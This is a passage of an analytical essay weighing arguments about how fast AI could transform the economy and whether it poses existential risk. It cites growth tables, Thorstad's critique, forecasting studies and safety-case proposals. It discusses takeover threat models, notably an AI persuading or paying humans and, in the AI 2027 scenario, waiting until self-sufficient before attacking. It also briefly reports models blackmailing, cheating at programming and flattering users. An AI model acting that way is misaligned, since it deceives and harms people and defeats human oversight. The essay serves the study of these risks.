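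The table converts several estimates into values of $c$, assuming that a tenth of the stock wears out each year. The conversion is rough, because Binder gives each kind of equipment its own rate of wear.

| Estimate, with all output reinvested | Doubling time | Implied $c$ | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and *The Industrial Explosion* | About 1 year | 1.3 years | 10 years |
| Binder: plants run day and night, with building delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 12 years |
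| Binder: plants run day and night on solar power and batteries, no delays | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 15 years |
| Binder: today's working hours, robots and computing at ten times the cost | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 21 years |
| All US fixed assets divided by a year's GDP | 2.4 years | 2.6 years | 24 years |

The last row uses Binder's figure of about $50 trillion for US fixed assets and the GDP of 2017, the year of his tables. It shows slower growth than his estimates because it includes houses, shops and hospitals, which a robot economy would not need to copy, but that growth is still far faster than today's. The US economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and Binder argues that it has little reason to invest much more because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

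The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of this kind depend on models with constant returns, in which the thousandth factory adds as much output as the first. In a standard growth model, the thousandth would add less. Suppose output rises with the 0.4 power of the stock, a common figure when the number of workers is fixed. A stock that at first reproduces its value in one year stops growing once it is about 46 times larger, because $c$, the time it takes to reproduce its value, has risen to ten years.

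Returns usually diminish because more machines have to share the same workers. If factories can make the workers too, that reason disappears. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, list this among three ways AI could speed up growth about tenfold. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judge such growth plausible but are not confident in it. They also co-wrote the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is hard to test, so someone can expect an industrial explosion without expecting doom.

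### Robots, chips and power in 2026

Binder's one-year doubling applies to an economy that has already changed its mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present US economy and finds that machinery and metals could double within months, but electricity would take about four years. Power stations are expensive, and electricity is already a large industry, so there is little spare capacity to redirect. The next doubling would take about two years.

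Even that first doubling would be a great change. US electricity production barely grew between 2005 and 2020 and has lately risen by 2 or 3 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take about 28 years to double. China builds power stations faster than any other country, and its last doubling took about 12 years.

A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that the energy needed to make solar panels limits how fast they can multiply. A panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. If half of all solar energy went into making more panels and the rest ran the mines, robots and factories, the solar energy supply would take at least about 1.4 years to double.

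Robots may be easier to multiply than the power supply. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, although from a tiny base and mostly for research and publicity. The tightest constraint Denain and Rivière found is the supply of reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint, which limits world output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think strong demand could raise that limit 10 to 30 times by 2030. Building a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, but converting an American car plant can take six to ten months. According to The American Spectator's *The Robot Revolution Is Nigh*, Tesla plans to convert its plant in Fremont, California, with a long-term goal of making a million humanoids a year.

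If one converted car plant could produce a million robots a year, the totals in *AI 2027* would seem less far-fetched, but Elon Musk's missed dates for driverless cars are a reason to wait until the robots appear. The United States would also start well behind China. It installed about 32,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 295,000 in China, and Chinese firms sold nearly 90 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, as Vision of Humanity reports.

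Chip production is harder to expand quickly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. The most advanced chips also depend on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, at around 50 a year. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong suggested that doubling chip production every year could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy to hold it back, and that raising the industry's production can compensate for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether money can speed up a very complex industry, and Binder acknowledged that he had not looked at chips in detail.

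His answer also depends on how much computing an AI worker needs. He assumes that one server can replace more than a hundred people, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Plausible values for that estimate span a factor of ten thousand. He tests a need ten times greater, but it could be a hundred times greater. In that case, each server would replace only about one person, and chips would be a large part of the economy.

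### Whether the whole economy can speed up

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use those products. Laboratories can speed up invention, but diffusion can go only as fast as institutions change, so they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

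One of their examples is electric power. The first central power stations opened in the 1880s, but factories gained little until about 40 years later. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rebuilt the factory around the flow of work, and changed how they trained and hired people.

Binder replies that diffusion could delay an industrial explosion by a few years but couldn't prevent one. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like trains or cars, because an employer can give them a job without rebuilding the business first. He also expects competition to defeat regulation, since any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

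This is a good reply if the machines can do everything a worker can. Robots that complete about half their household chores are more like the early electric motor, because someone has to redesign the work around what they can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor's history is therefore a better guide to partial automation than to full automation, and nobody knows how long the partial stage will last. Binder writes that a forecast of slow growth is a forecast that full automation won't happen, and so a claim about technology rather than economics.

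He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then. However, those would be the tasks that had taken longest to automate, and the workers moving to them would have to learn them in time.

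Vinding argues that removing the bottlenecks he expects in hardware and energy would require improving the whole economy, so he treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question about the economy as a whole. He accepts that growth has accelerated sharply before. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* gives Hanson's figures, which have the human economy doubling every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. But Vinding points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth slightly declined.

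That record shows that computing alone doesn't speed up an economy that still needs people for most of its work, but it is less informative about an economy that doesn't need them. Vinding's point about the physical limits on efficiency doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes that machines increase in number but don't improve.

Another reader on LessWrong asked who would want all this output, giving the example of buying a car every other day. The replies suggested arms races and grand projects to remake the world, which have no natural limit. That answer is reasonable for a government that feels threatened, but it makes the industrial explosion depend on politics as well as engineering. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very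 little indication of how likely it is.

### Cats, emus and people

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski doubts that intelligence gives much power over the physical world. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats for the rest of his life and still have no way to move one that refused. An AI on a server would be in the same position, Cegłowski says, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Having a body might not help much either. Einstein could have picked up the cat, but he would have used his strength, not his knowledge of physics. Cegłowski's last example is Australia's campaign against its emus in the 1930s, when soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat birds that scattered.

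The examples are good evidence that a more intelligent animal can lose a particular contest. They are weaker evidence about the long run, since people do get their cats to the vet, and people, not emus, decide how Australian farmland is used. Unlike people, cats and emus also can't read a message, accept a wage or believe a lie. Almost everyone who has built a factory got it built by talking to people, though Cegłowski treats having to do so as a handicap.

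People who expect a fast takeoff mainly answer the objection that an AI would need a body by saying that it could pay, persuade or instruct people to act for it. Some of this already happens. Waymo pays gig workers to shut its cars' doors, and Claude's protein designs went to outside laboratories. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic also broke into real organisations' computer systems.

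These results are strong evidence that software can affect things outside its data centre. But they are about brief contacts, and a factory requires thousands of people to cooperate for months. Persuading someone to give money in one conversation doesn't show that a machine could get them to follow its orders for a year. An intruder in a supplier's network could place or redirect an order for reducers, but it couldn't make the supplier's machines cut more of them. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which is still the best direct test of AI guidance for physical work, the models of mid-2025 helped only a little.

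Persuasion would probably help an AI most in getting permission to build. Some of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from laws, habits and caution, and a very persuasive AI could shorten those. In *AI 2027*, two frightened governments give Agent-5 land, money and exemptions, and its factories are built openly. Building openly would take much less persuasion than a hidden project, but it would also give people a long time to change their minds during construction.

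That delay matters because an AI without robots depends on people to keep its computers running. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could run their own mines, factories and chip plants with no human help. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says such systems could be close, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they might never exist. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, which chip plants need a lot of. Until an AI is self-sufficient, it would soon lose its own electricity if it killed or disabled most people. Agent-5 therefore works within the existing political system while humans can still unplug it, and its successor attacks only in 2030, after the robot economy has spread around the world. Slow factory growth would delay when an AI could survive without people, but a reckless AI, or a person using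 one, could still do great harm before then.

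## Who has to prove what

Nobody can yet check forecasts of self-copying factories, or of robots that stay clumsy for decades. Meanwhile, the two sides argue about which of them must provide evidence. Thorstad (2024) makes the clearest case, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only the claim about how fast it would grow from there.

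### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and controls their future.

He takes the size of the claim from its defenders. Chalmers, who named the proportionality thesis, imagined a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, gave a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Ordinary exponential growth, such as a doubling every two years, is too slow to fit these descriptions.

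The word "sustained" matters because fast growth often stops. In 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and in 2026 there were a little over 8 billion people.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to think that AI will not grow in this way:

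- The claim is extraordinary, by which he means that it has a low prior probability, so it needs strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process of improvement.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit every route. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
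- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Sustained explosive growth presumably has a low prior probability because earlier growth so often ran into bottlenecks, physical limits and new ideas that were harder to find. Someone who starts with a low probability for that reason, and then lowers it again for each obstacle, counts the same evidence twice.

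The difficulty of finding ideas may also matter less than it seems. Thorstad cites an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those years, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more effort than the last. If AI systems did the research, doubling computing power could allow twice as many of them to run, far more than the extra 15 per cent needed.

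This calculation leaves out the years it takes to build a chip plant. So, at least for hardware, bottlenecks and physical limits are better reasons to doubt rapid capability gain than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The point about intelligence and computing power depends on the units of measurement. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. But chess ratings are already logarithmic, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), itself a sceptical essay, points out that any exponential looks linear on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad asks defenders to name a better measure that does grow exponentially. That is a fair request to anyone whose argument depends on intelligence growing a thousandfold, but not all defenders' arguments depend on this.

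### Chalmers on Turing, and Bostrom on recalcitrance

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis using the example of Alan Turing. He argued that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. A 10 per cent gain in ability might therefore produce a next generation that is much more than 10 per cent better.

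Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. These objections are convincing. Recent estimates of how much each gain in AI ability speeds up AI research are much better evidence on the same question, though they too cover only part of AI's development.

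Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes the growth of intelligence $I$ as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R},$$

where $O$ is optimisation power, the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. If an AI does the work itself, $O$ rises in proportion to $I$. With constant recalcitrance, growth is then exponential. Bostrom goes further and supposes that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, so that growth is proportional to $I^2$ and therefore hyperbolic.

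His evidence is again Moore's law. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit of capacity must be falling.

Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since it rose 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. This doesn't follow for hardware, because the 18-fold rise is in the effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit. After 21 doublings, the next doubling adds about two million times as many transistors as the first did, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. With the 18-fold rise included, Bostrom's formula gives growth proportional to about $I^{1.8}$ instead of $I^2$, which is still hyperbolic.

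Thorstad's other objection is much stronger. Bostrom's argument depends on intelligence doubling along with hardware, but a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as intelligent in any ordinary sense.

Bostrom also suggested that a single software insight might be enough, or that an AI might improve greatly by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad says the insight is merely possible, with no evidence for it. On the library, he says humanity already has all that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Developers have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text. The models became capable at a wide range of tasks, as Bostrom might have hoped, but they did not suddenly become superintelligent.

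### How much growth would be dangerous

The main reply to Thorstad is that AI could be dangerous with far less growth than he argues against. In a comment on *Summary*, a post that condenses Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why an intelligence explosion would have to last longer than a few days. The reader argued that history changes course once humans have lost control and are no longer the most intelligent agents, however growth continues afterwards. A defender of the paper answered that without sustained acceleration the result would be like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history.

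That answer assumes the size of the change is what matters. People lost nothing to a rival when the human population grew. Something hostile with a modest lead over humans could matter more than a huge increase in human numbers.

Another reader thought the best arguments don't depend on measuring intelligence. If AI makes a year of research work cheap enough, AI could soon supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, similarly separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If AI reached the level of a good human researcher and never became cleverer, Thorstad would be right that the singularity hypothesis is false. But by Chan and colleagues' estimate, one company's computers could then do the work of about 20 million researchers.

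Thorstad approves of attempts to argue for AI risk without an explosion, but he thinks they face three hurdles:

- Slower growth gives rivals time to compete and people time to react, so it is harder to show that one AI would come to dominate the world.
- Weaker AI has to do its damage by ordinary means such as hacking and persuasion. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of ending humanity.
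- A more distant danger is a weaker reason to act today.

The demand to show how an AI would do it is reasonable, and Yudkowsky's best-known answer, molecular machinery, has serious gaps. He also answers without naming a method. In his reply to Chollet on the MIRI site, he imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. People today might be equally unable to recognise a superintelligence's plan.

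This explains why critics can't expect a complete list of methods. It gives no reason to think any particular thing is possible, because the same person in 1517 couldn't have known that the air conditioner was possible and a perpetual motion machine wasn't.

### How much evidence a low prior demands

Thorstad gives no figure for his low prior, but we can calculate how strong the evidence for an explosion would have to be for any given figure. The table shows the likelihood ratio needed to move someone from one probability to another.

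| Starting probability | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 8,991 to 1 |
| 1% | 11 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 891 to 1 |
| 10% | – | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 50% | – | – | 9 to 1 |

Several modest findings can add up to strong evidence. Five independent findings, each two and a half times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't, would together favour it by about 98 to 1. But independent findings are hard to find. AI systems now write more code, complete longer tasks and score higher on benchmarks, yet these results all come from the same few models and the same surge in spending, so they are closer to one finding than to three.

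The choice of starting probability matters just as much, because moving from the second row of the table to the third has the same effect as evidence at 11 to 1. The choice depends on which past cases one counts, and Laplace's rule of succession shows how far apart the answers can be. Someone who counts 100 earlier technologies, none of which improved itself out of human control, gets a chance of 1 in 102 that the next one will. Someone who counts only the arrival of minds far more capable than any before them has one case, human beings, who did take over the planet, so the rule gives a chance of 2 in 3 that the next such minds will too.

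Neither figure is a serious forecast. The list of technologies includes many, such as the bicycle, that could never have designed their successors, and anyone who chooses human beings as the example already knows how that case turned out. But the same rule gives probabilities almost 70 times apart depending on the list, and most of the dispute over who has to prove what is about which list to use.

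The record of economic growth can support either side. On Hanson's figures, growth has jumped twice in the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, with farming and with industry. Averaged over that time, the chance of a jump in any one century is less than 0.1 per cent. But one reader of the forum summary noted that growth has sped up over the very long run, roughly along a hyperbola, and thought it wouldn't be extraordinary for this to continue. Growth in the world's population and economy hasn't sped up since the 1960s, though, so any further acceleration would need a new cause. Advocates say AI is that cause, but they still have to give evidence for it.

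Yudkowsky uses human minds to test arguments rather than to set a prior. In the same reply to Chollet, he writes that anyone who argues against superhuman AI should explain why the argument doesn't also rule out humans far outperforming chimpanzees. If the cleverest humans show the limit of intelligence, then the cleverest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets should have shown that nobody could reach the Moon. Chollet had argued that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky asks why that didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

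Human evolution is an excellent test of claims that superhuman AI is impossible, but it is much less useful against Thorstad, who accepts that an intelligence explosion may be physically possible. Evolution took millions of years to get from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to people, so it shows how large a gap in ability can be but not how quickly anyone could cross it.

### Belief and precaution

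Even someone who thinks an explosion unlikely may have good reason to prepare for one. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$. On average it pays for itself if the probability of the loss is above $C/L$. Most precautions remove only part of a risk. If this one removes a share $f$, the probability has to satisfy

$$p > \frac{C}{fL}.$$

The table uses invented costs and a loss of $100 trillion, which is somewhat less than a year of world output.

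| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful safety tests | $10 billion | 10% | 0.1% |
| Nearly useless safety tests | $10 billion | 0.1% | 10% |
| A halt to AI research | $10 trillion | 50% | 20% |

With these numbers, someone who gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance should disbelieve the forecast, pay for the useful tests and oppose the halt, and these positions are consistent. The two sides often misunderstand each other because sceptics who call an explosion very unlikely seem to be saying that nobody should prepare for one, while people who want preparations seem to be saying that one is likely. Each side then demands proof of a claim the other may not have made.

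According to his interviewer, Wiblin, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* he writes that its dangers might warrant restrictions. He suggests measures ranging from careful monitoring to a monthly limit on capability gains and bans on certain methods.

Thorstad also draws practical conclusions from his doubts. For example, he thinks windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share any enormous profits, become less urgent if growth will be slow. That's true, but a clause costs a company very little unless the windfall arrives, so it would be worth having even if the probability is low.

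The sceptics' best argument about precautions concerns $f$, the share of risk removed. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares designing safeguards for human-level AI now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of the car, though they themselves write that "hard to predict" doesn't mean "impossible to prepare for". Thorstad similarly notes that safety methods for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be useless for today's neural networks. If he and Littman are right, even a high probability of disaster doesn't justify much early technical work. The argument is weaker against precautions that don't depend on how the AI works, such as requiring companies to report accidents. It has also become somewhat weaker now that researchers have capable systems to test their methods on.

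### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that preparation should begin immediately because there is a non-zero chance of superintelligence arriving early. On its own, this argument is too broad. As $L$ grows, $C/L$ shrinks towards zero, so a large enough loss would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability.

In 2007 Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability still gives an expected death toll that outweighs five dollars. Almost everyone thinks paying would be a mistake, although philosophers disagree about why. Yudkowsky doesn't use this reasoning to defend precautions against AI, because he thinks disaster is likely.

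Basing policy on such calculations has two practical problems. When an event has no precedent, nobody can tell whether its chance is one in a million or one in a billion, and that difference changes the result a thousandfold. The precaution might also have its own tiny chance of an enormous loss. Halting AI might remove a one-in-a-million chance that AI destroys humanity, but it might also prevent AI from stopping a pandemic that had the same chance of destroying humanity. The two risks would then cancel out, however large the loss.

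People routinely buy insurance and build flood defences against risks of one in a hundred, and nobody accuses them of being swayed by a tiny chance of a huge loss. Anyone who wants expensive precautions against AI therefore has to show that the risk is large enough to estimate, even if it is well below one half.

### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the right kind of evidence for any probability. The three critics founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They complain that the book's central claim rests on parables. That claim is that AI trained by today's methods will have alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. One chapter has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and a series of scenes about an invented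 company, but almost no research on real systems.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's AI. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could cast suspicion on a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone.

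Yudkowsky and Soares are right that if training makes both a safe AI and a secretly dangerous one behave well, good behaviour shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because it is about equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio near one). But the online appendix to their book also lists bad behaviour as support, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, another that cheated at programming and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely flattering. Such behaviour can support their theory only if its absence would have counted against it, a rule Yudkowsky has taught his own readers for years.

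Barnett and colleagues add that blackmail, cheating and flattery are human failings, not alien ones. This objection is weaker because, as one reader of their post remarked, a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

Another reader defended arguments from logic on the grounds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial. The reader has a point, because we shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to test a forecast of one. But if nobody can test a claim until it is too late, outsiders can't tell whether the argument for it is good. The two sides could test parts of it earlier by writing down, before the next generation of models, how often each expects deception in a fixed set of trials.

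Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that people will get only one try at making superintelligence safe. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They expect a long middle period in which AI is as hard to shut down as a company like Microsoft, but no more able than such a company to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons that will roast their owners once grown, however fast they grew. But owners who had years with half-grown dragons would learn something about them, so this part of the dispute depends largely on how fast AI improves.

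The claim about speed is easier to test. Yudkowsky said his analysis rules out a path of smooth progress past the human level. Thorstad, by contrast, writes that ideas run out "after a while" and that limits arrive "eventually". If AI progress accelerated for the next five years, he could still say that nobody had yet seen sustained growth. A date or a size would make his position easier to test.

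### Eight weeks of argument between experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides could persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe the project's 22 participants in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned group consisted of experts in AI or in threats to humanity. The sceptical group was mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

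The table gives each group's median estimates. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Severe harm also includes a major fall in population or well-being.

| Forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

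Weeks of reading and discussion moved the sceptics about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1 would have. The concerned group moved in the opposite direction, about as much as evidence with a ratio of 1.3 to 1 would have moved them. The sceptics would have needed evidence with a ratio of about 208 to 1 to reach the concerned group's final figure.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that the participants had misunderstood one another or hadn't tried. Disagreements about what would happen before 2030 also explained little of the gap. The groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer could be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

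The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about the longer run, and they had a deeper difference in outlook. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would stay safely in charge beside something much more intelligent than they are. This is the same dispute as the one over which past cases to count, and it explains why neither group felt that it had the burden of proof.

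The thousand-year forecasts are surprisingly close. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also stresses that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. The sceptics may therefore disagree more about how soon the danger will arrive than about whether it exists. But the long-term question also covers much milder outcomes than extinction, so the two rows of the table aren't directly comparable.

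Short-term questions can still indicate whose judgement to trust. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach that standard in 2025, so the experts were closer, though both groups had thought it unlikely. The result suggests that sceptical forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI, but it is very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

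In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, who had never agreed to debate, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The researchers used language models to break down the guests' statements into conclusions and premises, then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs.

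The table shows what kinds of premise the speakers used and where their disagreements started.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers mostly agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be terrible, but disagreed about what would happen next and why. In one comparison of LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, four of their other disagreements would have disappeared if they had agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

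Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and language models both extracted the premises and judged which ones clashed. Two human reviewers found few faults in a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check the comparisons. The study may also understate conflicts over values, because it compares opinions about risk rather than proposals for what to do. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how much of today's income, or of the benefits of AI, anyone should give up to make it less likely.

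### Asking developers for a safety case

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing their frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one from every operator of an offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

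Such a rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the system. Skeptics of AI risk could still believe that an intelligence explosion is improbable, but a developer would have to justify that belief for its own model. How much this slows AI down depends on the standard of proof, and could range from blocking every large training run, if certainty is required, to blocking none, if a plausible document is enough.

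The threshold for precautions suggests a standard between these. Suppose that stopping a run would cost $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Continuing is then worth the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000. No developer could show this from experience alone, because it would need about 60,000 comparable runs without a catastrophe to be reasonably confident. An oil company can draw on measured failure rates for valves and pumps, but an AI developer would have few past cases and would have to rely heavily on an argument about how its system works and what it could do. Sceptics could fairly raise the same questions about that argument that they have always raised about Yudkowsky's.
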